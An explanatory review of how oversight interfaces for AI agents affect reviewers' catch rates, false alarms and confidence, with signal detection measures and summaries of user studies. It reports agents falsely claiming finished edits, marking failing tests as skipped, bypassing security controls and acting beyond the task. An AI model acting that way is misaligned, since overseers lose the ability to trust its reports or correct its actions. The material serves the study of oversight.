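# AI oversight interfaces that raise confidence without raising catch rates, and how to test for it

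## What oversight interfaces show and what reviewers are meant to catch

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. It takes a goal in plain language, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a command line or someone's email account. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, distinguish agents by their autonomy, which excludes systems that only auto-complete code. The distinction matters because agents act on their mistakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an error that would only produce bad text in a conversation can instead lead to a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer. Agents are now consumer products too. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes OpenAI's Dots, which each have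 their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. They keep working after the user closes the chat, and they ask for approval before sensitive actions.

A reviewer is the person who judges an agent's actions or finished work, and may be the user who set the task, an operator responsible for many agents, or an auditor who arrives weeks later. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed software developers and describe four stages of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, agreeing on a plan with it, watching while it runs, and reviewing afterwards.

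Reviewers mostly have to judge an agent's work from a display of it. The oversight interface is the set of screens through which a person follows, approves or reviews what an agent does, and the trace is the record of steps shown on those screens. Traces can be long. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Few people will read that much for every task, so agent developers shorten and organize the trace and add progress markers. These choices affect both how confident reviewers feel and how many bad actions they catch, and experiments have found that confidence can rise without a matching rise in the number caught.

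### The main elements

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine agents that operate a computer through its screen and sorts their features. These include where on the screen an action occurs, a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, a preview of the next step, the running status and the user's permission to proceed. Commercial products show reviewers most of these in one of five forms.

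A live timeline is a trace that updates while the agent works. The session log of GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, is one example. It shows the model's reasoning and the tools it used to understand the code, change it and check the result. Users can follow progress there in real time and redirect or stop the agent, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. Each Copilot commit (a saved set of code changes) now links to the session that produced it. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), the link is meant to help people understand why Copilot made a change, during code review or a later audit. Office software has similar screens, such as the activity view in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which shows the status of tasks, how an agent completed a request and when it needs the user's input.

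Step summaries replace raw entries with short statements of what the agent is doing or has done. In Google's programming environment Antigravity, the agent draws up a task list, which Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes as a way to communicate its progress. When it launched the product, Google (2025) also justified summaries on the grounds that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Its slogan was "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", where artifacts are the plans, lists, screenshots and recordings that the agent produces as it works. Google wrote that these let users verify the agent's logic "at a glance" and build trust.

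A receipt is a short statement, shown after an agent acts, of what it did and on what evidence. Antigravity's version is the walkthrough, a file the agent writes after it finishes coding. It summarises how the agent checked the new program and may include a screenshot or a browser recording. Google intends it both as an explanation and as a place for feedback. A user can comment on the screenshot, and the agent then changes the program and updates the walkthrough.

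A review pane brings together a summary, evidence and checks so that a reviewer can decide whether to accept or reject the work. OpenAI's *Review* describes the pane in Codex, the company's coding agent, as a place to understand what Codex changed, give targeted feedback and decide what to keep. The pane shows added and removed lines file by file. Reviewers can accept or revert all the changes, one file or a single block of lines. If they run an automated code review, its comments appear beside the relevant lines.

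An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse one action before it runs. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic describes the agent's modes as different tradeoffs between convenience and oversight, and the usual starting mode has moved toward convenience. In current versions, most interactive sessions begin in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Manual mode's prompts for many commands also include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

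### Where the displayed content comes from

Some of what these screens show is written by the agent, and some is recorded by other software. The Antigravity task list and walkthrough are the agent's own descriptions of its work. The Codex review pane draws on Git, the software that tracks changes to a project's files, so it shows those changes whether or not the agent reports them. Copilot's session log includes both the model's written reasoning and the output of setup commands, which comes from the machine that ran them.

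An agent's account of itself can be wrong without any intent to mislead. Chen and colleagues note that an agent operating a computer has only a partial view of it. Windows change independently of the agent, permission requests appear after it has formed a plan, and its record may already be out of date. Passi and Singh also consider the explanations a model composes afterwards to be unstable evidence, often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and a poor substitute for a reliable record.

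*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a case from an online forum in which a user discovered that one of 15 files had not changed, although the agent had reported that it had. A task list that the agent fills in itself could show that job as finished, with a green check mark, because the list would repeat the agent's false report.

Marks that come from other software are more reliable, but they often establish less than a reviewer might assume. GitHub labels Copilot's commits "Verified" because they carry a digital signature. The signature is evidence of where the commit came from, but the code may still be faulty. In the work-management product ClickUp, an agent's run can end as "Completed" or "Failed". ClickUp's *Super Agents Activity* defines "Completed" as "There were no issues" and "Failed" as meaning that one or more steps were not completed. A run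 in which the agent carried out every step on the wrong list would seem to count as completed. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct, but when one forum user in the collection by Mittal and colleagues asked an agent to make failing tests pass, it marked them to be skipped.

Independent records also have gaps. The Codex pane works only for projects under Git, so it does not show an email sent or a setting changed on a remote server. By default it focuses on uncommitted changes, and reviewers must switch the view to see the rest. It also mixes in the user's own edits. Even a direct record of commands can be incomplete without looking so. OpenAI tells developers that the record of its agents' commands does not indicate when output has been cut short.

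### What counts as a bad action

A bad action is one that is harmful or wrong, and users' complaints illustrate the range. Mittal and colleagues examined 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and sorted the failures into 23 categories. Several describe actions a reviewer would want to stop: working outside the task, taking consequential steps without asking, bypassing a security control to get past an obstacle, and exposing private information. Others, such as flattery or wasted computing time, concern manner or efficiency, and a reviewer could reasonably let them pass. False reports of completed work are hard to catch in any display of actions. In the case of the 15 files, an edit never took place, so a reviewer of the trace would have had to notice a missing entry.

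A correct result does not rule out a bad action either. Passi and Singh describe an agent in a biology laboratory whose task was to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged the measurements for each fly and then averaged across the group. The chosen fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and a check of the output alone would have passed it. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Whether such a shortcut counts as bad depends on the standards of the work, so anyone testing reviewers on it has to settle that beforehand.

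### Feeling informed and detecting

Trust is a reviewer's general expectation that an agent or tool will perform well. Confidence is how sure a reviewer says they are of a particular judgement, for instance that it was safe to let one command run. A reviewer can distrust an agent in general and still be certain that its last edit was fine.

Neither measures detection. The measure for that is the catch rate, the share of bad actions that reviewers identify and stop or report. Testers also need the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that reviewers wrongly stop or report, because a reviewer who stopped everything would catch every bad action and make the agent useless. Nobody can calculate a catch rate in ordinary work, since nobody knows how many bad actions reviewers missed. Testers therefore use planted bad actions, which are harmful or wrong actions that they make harmless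 and then add to the reviewed material, so they know which actions reviewers should catch.

In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad. One group of reviewers works from a plain log, and a comparable group works from a polished timeline of the same run. Each group catches 8 of the bad actions and wrongly stops 49 of the 980 acceptable ones, so both have a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. After each judgement, the reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The average is 4.2 with the log and 5.4 with the timeline.

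Reviewers who saw the timeline may be right to feel better informed, since they can probably explain more clearly what the agent was doing and why it opened a particular file. But 98% of the run was acceptable, and most of what they learned may concern that part. Reviewers missed 12 bad actions with either display. With the timeline, more of those 12 may have been high-confidence misses, meaning that the reviewer accepted a bad action and reported being sure. A reviewer who is sure has less reason to reopen the file or ask a colleague. The averages cannot show whether high-confidence misses increased, because the extra confidence might be entirely in correct judgements.

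### The steps to a catch

To catch a problem, a reviewer has to notice that something needs attention, look in the right place, interpret what is there and act on it. A pause button, for example, is of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh make a related argument about oversight in general, that intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control.

Problems are hardest to notice when the screen looks normal, as it would if a check mark appeared next to an edit that was never made. Whether reviewers look in the right place depends on the layout. Copilot sometimes hands part of a job to a helper agent, and since March 2026 GitHub (2026) has collapsed the helper's activity by default, with a small display of its current task. Reviewers can open the full output with one click, but they need a reason to do so.

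A reviewer can see the evidence and still misinterpret it. In the same fly laboratory, analyses sometimes move between two programming languages, one that counts from zero and one that counts from one. An agent that overlooks the difference attaches every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, so a reviewer has to know how the signals should line up to catch the error.

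Reviewers also face obstacles when they need to act. OpenAI advises users of ChatGPT agent to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious, but this helps only users who have already noticed a problem. The effect of stopping also depends on the product. A correction sent to Copilot takes effect only after the agent finishes its current tool call, and ending the session doesn't remove commits it has already pushed. Users can also act too early. Google's tutorial for Antigravity says they can accept all of an agent's changes "without looking into details".

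Because a catch requires every step, a loss at one step can cancel a gain at another. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers complete each of the four steps for 80% of the bad actions that reach it. They then catch 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If a new timeline made them notice every bad action that reached that step, and nothing else changed, the catch rate would rise to 51%. If the same timeline also hid so much detail that they looked in the right place only 60% of the time, the catch rate would be 38%.

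## Measuring detection, false alarms and confidence

A test of an oversight interface has to measure both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate of the same reviewers. It should also record how sure they were of each judgement, how long they took, how serious the missed actions were and whether each catch came in time to prevent harm. Ratings of trust or usefulness take far less effort to collect than these measurements. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a similar choice for regulators, between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take considerable resources.

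Ratings cannot replace these numbers because the value of oversight depends on its results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Reviewers cannot judge this well because they do not know about the bad actions they missed.

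### Ratings compared with performance

The best-known evidence comes from explainable AI, the study of how to show people why a system gave a particular answer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two shortcuts that researchers there often took. Researchers would ask people how much they trusted or liked a system, or give them a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide and make no decision of their own.

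Participants saw 24 pictures of plates of food and had to say whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time explained its answers with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 people gave their own answers, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

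People predicting the AI's answer trusted it more with the pictures (3.55 out of 5, against 3.40 with the ingredient list), while people making the decision trusted it more with the ingredient list (3.68 against 3.44). Yet when the AI was wrong, the people making the decision answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and only 48% with the list. When the AI was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

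Compared with recommendations alone, explanations of either kind raised trust ratings from 3.17 to 3.56 and accuracy from 68% to 74%. A design team could therefore have relied on users' ratings to decide whether to add explanations, but not to decide which kind to add, because users gave higher ratings to the kind with which they missed more errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions, as usability testers often do. Eight preferred the pictures, so this group resembled the people doing the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants examine the explanations more closely. Reviewers who think aloud while reading an agent's trace in a usability session may be unusually careful for the same reason.

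In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles to solve alone, then showed them an AI's answer, and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed flat, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence on a five-point scale barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. Nobody took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so some of that rise may have come from the extra look alone.

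In a separate experiment with 80 people and questions from a law school admission test, higher ratings went with better performance. Participants who read explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, although the differences in trust were not significant. But they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers, and their ratings did not reflect this.

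Ratings sometimes track performance, but a team cannot know whether its own ratings do until it has measured performance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) draw on 22 studies of whether people follow good AI advice and reject bad advice. They similarly argue that trust scores do not show whether people are relying on a system appropriately.

### Signal detection theory

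A catch rate can also mislead by itself, since a reviewer can raise it by flagging more of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell bad items from acceptable ones and how readily the reviewer flags items. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

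Each judgement has one of four outcomes. If the action is bad, the reviewer either flags it (a catch, or "hit" in the theory's usual vocabulary) or accepts it (a miss). If the action is acceptable, the reviewer either flags it (a false alarm) or accepts it (a correct acceptance, usually called a "correct rejection" because the reviewer rejects the idea that something is wrong). With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the theory gives two measures:

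d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For example, z is 0 for a proportion of 0.50, about 1 for 0.84 and about −1 for 0.16. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), is 0 for a reviewer who cannot tell bad actions from acceptable ones and grows as the two become easier to tell apart. The criterion, c, measures how much suspicion a reviewer needs before flagging an action. It is positive for reviewers who flag reluctantly and negative for those who flag readily.

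The formulas come from a simple model in which the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about every action. Suspicion varies around an average of 0 for acceptable actions and around a higher average, d′, for bad ones, with the same spread. The reviewer flags anything above a threshold, t. The reviewer therefore flags a share F of acceptable actions, where z(F) = −t, and a share H of bad actions, where z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. Adding them and multiplying by −½ gives t − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages.

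Suppose two groups of reviewers each judge 220 actions, of which 20 are bad, one group with interface A and the other with interface B:

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Catches (of 20 bad actions) | 12 | 16 |
| Misses | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms (of 200 acceptable actions) | 10 | 40 |
| Correct acceptances | 190 | 160 |
| H | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| z(H) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | −1.64 | −0.84 |
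| d′ | 1.90 | 1.68 |
| c | 0.70 | 0 |

B has a much higher catch rate, but only because its reviewers flag more actions. Its d′ is slightly lower than A's. If A's reviewers lowered their threshold until their false-alarm rate was also 0.20, the model predicts that they would catch about 85% of the bad actions, compared with 80% for B. Twenty bad actions are too few to establish that A is the better display, but these results give no reason to think that B helps people tell good actions from bad ones.

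Overall accuracy would also mislead. A's reviewers judged 92% of the actions correctly and B's 80%, but someone who accepted everything without looking would score 91% with a catch rate of zero.

The choice between A and B also depends on what errors cost. B's reviewers missed four fewer bad actions and raised 30 more false alarms, so with these results B does less damage if one miss costs more than 7.5 false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which sets out a test of people's skill in working with AI, gives the general rule for the best threshold:

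β* = [P(acceptable) ÷ P(bad)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) ÷ (V_H + C_M)]

P is the share of actions of each kind. V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct acceptance and a catch, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. A reviewer should flag an action once the evidence is β* times as likely to come from a bad action as from an acceptable one. The example has ten acceptable actions for each bad one, so if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm and correct judgements carry no extra value, β* is 1. In the model, this corresponds to c = 0, the threshold B's reviewers already use. A team in that position might still do better to keep A and ask its reviewers to flag more readily, if they can do so without losing sensitivity. In practice, reviewers' thresholds also shift with prevalence, the share of items that are bad.

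What a screen shows can also shift the criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how much detail the models saw about how each recommendation had been checked. The models rejected 99.3% of the bad recommendations when given no account of the checks and 100% when given the most detailed one. But the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. A tester who measured only catch rates would have missed this increase. Human reviewers may react differently, and the evidence of each error was always shown.

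The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, so d′ can't be calculated when a reviewer catches everything. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of bad actions, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976. Testers make the same adjustment to false alarms. They should calculate d′ separately for each reviewer where they have enough judgements, because pooling people with different thresholds tends to understate d′.

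Testers must also decide what counts as one item, which may not be obvious in an agent's trace. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the bad actions and raises two false alarms. If the tester counts 200 acceptable steps in the log, the false-alarm rate F is 0.01 and sensitivity d′ is 2.58. If a summary groups the same work into 20 acceptable steps, F is 0.10 and d′ falls to 1.53, although the reviewer did nothing differently. To compare two interfaces fairly, testers therefore need to score both on the same underlying items, however each one groups them on screen.

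### Comparing confidence with outcomes

Reviewers should rate their confidence immediately after each judgement, before they learn the answer. The simplest summary is their average confidence on catches and their average confidence on misses. With a useful display, confidence should be clearly higher on catches, since reviewers would then have some sense of when they might be wrong. If a new interface raises both averages equally, reviewers have become surer without getting better at recognising their own mistakes.

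Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, collected such ratings from 36 people who wrote Python programs with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the checks on screen did not reveal. Participants left 43 of 71 of these defects unresolved. In the first round, their average confidence that the finished program met its requirements was 4.30 out of 5 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. A manager who saw only these ratings would have had little idea which programs were faulty.

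Testers should also report the share of misses that are high-confidence, using a confidence cut-off set in advance. With a cut-off of 4 out of 5, 34 of the 43 misses in this experiment (79%) were high-confidence. Testers should report the raw count as well, because the share can rise even when fewer bad actions get through. For example, an interface that reduced misses from eight to four and high-confidence misses from four to three would raise the share from 50% to 75%.

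Self-rated thoroughness did track results. Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and the ratings averaged 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. The sixteen people who resolved one hidden defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were less useful for comparing people, since those who generally rated themselves higher did not reliably check more. It may therefore be worth asking about thoroughness when the same person uses both interfaces.

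A calibration curve shows how often reviewers are right at each level of confidence. Reviewers state the probability that each judgement is correct, say from 50% to 100%, and the tester groups judgements with similar stated probabilities. The tester then plots the share of judgements in each group that were correct against the stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If reviewers said they were 90% sure of each of 100 judgements but only 70 were correct, that point lies 20 percentage points below the line, which indicates overconfidence. Ratings from 1 to 5 can show whether accuracy rises with confidence, but they can't be compared with the diagonal unless each number stands for a probability.

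But good calibration does not guarantee good detection. In the earlier example, a reviewer who accepted all 220 actions and said "91% sure" each time would miss all 20 bad actions, yet be almost perfectly calibrated because the other 200 were acceptable. The problem would show up in the reviewer's average confidence on misses, which would be as high as on everything else.

Like the catch rate, all these measures require knowing which actions should have been flagged, because a reviewer who accepts an action with a confidence of 5 may be right or may have missed a problem. Investigating the flagged actions only separates catches from false alarms. Misses are among the accepted actions, which people seldom check again, so a curve drawn only from checked cases would leave out the errors that matter most.

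### Time, severity and prevention

An interface that doubles the catch rate may also triple the time each review takes, so testers should report time per item beside the catch rate but leave time out of any combined score. *Measuring the Human Contribution* explains that a candidate who passes on an AI's output unread is always the fastest, so rewarding speed would penalise checking. In the Python experiment, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time included repairing the code, so not all of the extra five minutes went on checking.

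In the plain catch rate, a misnamed file counts the same as a deleted database. Severity weighting assigns each planted action a weight based on the harm it would do, and the weighted rate is the total weight of the caught actions divided by the total weight of all planted actions. Suppose 16 of the 20 planted actions are minor, with a weight of 1, and four are grave, with a weight of 10, for a total weight of 56. Reviewers who catch 15 minor actions and one grave one have a plain catch rate of 80% but a weighted rate of 25/56, or 45%. Reviewers who catch eight minor actions and all four grave ones have a plain rate of 60% and a weighted rate of 48/56, or 86%.

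The weights are judgements, and testers who choose them after seeing the results can make almost any interface score best. Testers should choose the weights beforehand and publish the unweighted figures as well. Alternatively, they can set a limit on serious misses that good results elsewhere cannot offset. *Measuring the Human Contribution* uses this approach to grade people. A candidate who leaks private information stays below the basic standard for that task, however good the rest of the work is. The designers have so far tried their grading rules only on simulated candidates.

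A test can also measure whether reviewers act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience checked an AI's scores for teaching videos, including 26 that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers measured detection by how much participants agreed with each AI score, which gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.77. This means a randomly chosen wrong score had a 77% chance of drawing less agreement than a randomly chosen correct one, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers separately recorded whether participants moved their own scores toward the wrong AI score, because people can doubt a score and still let it influence them.

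When an agent acts in the world, even a clear objection can come too late to stop it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, proposes measuring time to resolution as well as detection. For live timelines and approval prompts, testers can report a prevention rate, the share of bad actions that reviewers stopped before they took effect. If reviewers flag 16 of 20 bad actions but six of the flags come after the command has finished, the catch rate is 80% and the prevention rate is 50%. Testers should measure the time until the agent stops. Since the planted actions are harmless, they also need to record when each one would have done its damage. A receipt arrives too late for prevention, so testers should instead measure how much of the damage the reviewer could still undo.

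### Trust as a design goal

Designers may object that trust is a legitimate goal in itself. People avoid tools they distrust, and an interface that catches errors well is no help if nobody wants to use it. A reviewer who distrusts a reliable agent also stops acceptable work and loses the time the agent was meant to save.

Reviewers' trust in an agent should follow its performance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives the usual criterion that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An interface with a polished timeline fails this criterion if it raises trust while the agent makes as many mistakes as before and reviewers catch no more of them. Testers can check for this by showing one group a reliable agent and another group an unreliable one through the same interface. If both groups report equal trust, their trust is not following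 performance.

A reviewer whose trust in a system matches its performance can still miss its errors. *CRiDiT* (2026) measures calibration as the gap between a person's trust and an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, and counts a large positive gap as over-trust. A reviewer who correctly believes that 98% of an agent's actions are acceptable might have no gap and still approve the unacceptable 2%.

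Some useful designs may lower trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence behind an AI's advice reported relying on the system less, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This is a correlation, so distrust may have led people to the evidence, or the evidence may have made them more doubtful. Either way, a review pane that leads people to open the underlying files could receive lower trust ratings than one that doesn't.

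Benk and Sokol object more broadly that calibrating trust presupposes known correct answers, which many real decisions lack. The same limit applies to catch rates. Testers can plant a leaked password because everyone agrees it is wrong. If competent reviewers disagree about an action, such as rewriting working code without asking, testers can measure how often they object to it but cannot count an acceptance as a miss.

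## Tests of agent timelines, summaries and review panes

Researchers have begun to test displays of agents' work on tasks with known answers, so that they can count misses as well as collect ratings. An older experiment with a much simpler system, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), found that showing people more can make errors harder to catch. Participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model, and some also saw the weight the model gave each feature. When the model was simple, seeing the weights helped people predict its output. But people who saw the weights were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, and the researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded them.

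An agent's trace is far longer than a list of weights, so designers have tried to make it manageable by summarising and reorganising it.

### A redesigned trace for a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that works in a web browser. The interface lists the agent's plan and every action in text, summarizes groups of actions and keeps screenshots. The participants were employees of a large technology firm who already knew how agents work.

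In the first study, 12 people each gave the agent three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online cart, collect a website's tuna appetisers in a file, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that ran to the end, people and agent together got 16 wrong, including 10 of 12 on the aquarium task. In six of those 10, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant, who had added side dishes to the pizza order, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Many participants looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong, which gives little protection against a wrong total that looks plausible.

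The second study tried three shorter summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer, with check marks, and the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged three finished tasks with each summary. Two of the three answers were wrong.

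| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers identified | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The error-finding rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. The difference is large, but it may not come from the display, because each summary was tested on different tasks and the errors in the specification group may have been easier to find. Reviewers also took longest with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. They preferred the specification, then the citation summary, then the flowchart, which matches the order of their results. They liked the full trace least but ranked it best for checking an answer.

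For the third study, the researchers built a review pane around the specification and compared it with the ordinary trace. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reviewer to the relevant screenshot and passage of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. The researchers balanced the order of interfaces and tasks. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. After each verdict, they rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

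Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new pane. The paper does not divide this into catches and false alarms, but its figures allow the calculation. Each interface received 48 judgements, 24 of them on wrong answers, so the percentages mean 35 and 37 correct judgements. The paper also gives the average confidence for each combination of answer and verdict, and with whole-number ratings those averages fit only one breakdown:

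| | Ordinary trace | New review pane |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 | 24 |
| Average confidence on catches | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Average confidence on misses | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence on right answers accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The catch rate was therefore 54% with both interfaces. Accuracy rose only because there were two fewer false alarms. That difference would raise d′, but the increase would depend on just two judgements.

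The confidence figures are more troubling than the flat catch rate. With the ordinary trace, reviewers who accepted an answer were much surer when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the new pane, they were about equally sure whether it was right (4.71) or wrong (4.82). A supervisor could therefore have found errors by rechecking answers accepted with low confidence when reviewers used the ordinary trace, but low confidence would not have been a useful guide when they used the new pane.

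These results are imprecise. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report them as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. For confidence on misses, g was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88). That interval is only a rough guide because the calculation treats the 22 misses as independent, although at most 12 people made them. For confidence overall, g was 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51), and for accuracy it was 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94). A simple calculation for the catch rate, which also treats judgements as independent, allows for a true difference of about 28 percentage points in either direction, so the pane could help detection considerably or harm it.

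The pane may also have saved time. Reviewers who caught an error took 230 seconds with it and 271 with the ordinary trace, though this interval also includes zero (g = −0.65, from −1.54 to 0.12). An interface that gave the same catch rate in less time would be worth having if it did not also make people surer of their misses. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, and several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. The researchers also wrote the pane's annotations by hand, which could have affected the comparison, because automatically generated ones might introduce mistakes.

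### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues observed 36 programmers, who all used the same interface. The experiment varied the agent's code, which could be correct, visibly broken (the automatic checks failed) or silently defective (the checks passed). It therefore did not compare interfaces, but it is useful to interface designers because the researchers recorded how far each person got in checking the code.

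Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects, usually with high confidence, although the instructions had told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. Few ignored the warning, and in only six of the 71 tasks did someone rely on the automatic checks alone. The main sequence went as follows:

| Stage reached | All tasks (71) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some further check | 65 | 33 | 32 |
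| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved it | 26 | 9 | 17 |

Participants resolved the other two defects outside this sequence, without a targeted test.

One task shows why a further check was often not enough. The agent had to total members' charges at a gym, and its code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 of the 43 misses, participants ran only general checks, such as rerunning the same example or asking the agent to check its own work, and in six they did nothing extra. In five more, they tested a real risk unrelated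 to the defect. In another five, they had the evidence on screen and misread it, and in the last four they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

Most misses thus occurred before anyone had looked in the right place, when extra detail in a trace helps little unless it suggests what to test. Reviewers need some idea of what could go wrong, and the worst failures may be the hardest to anticipate. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, who thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. Users who had already encountered a particular failure thought it was easier to notice than those who had not.

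Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, while their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. They did not check more often in the second round, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Once participants had evidence that exposed a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Practice or suspicion may explain some of this, since one participant began to think "there might be a trap in the questions". A team that tracked only confidence would have missed this near doubling of the catch rate, and in the review-pane study it would have seen an improvement even though the catch rate did not improve.

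A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a program that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is no more than a lead for further work.

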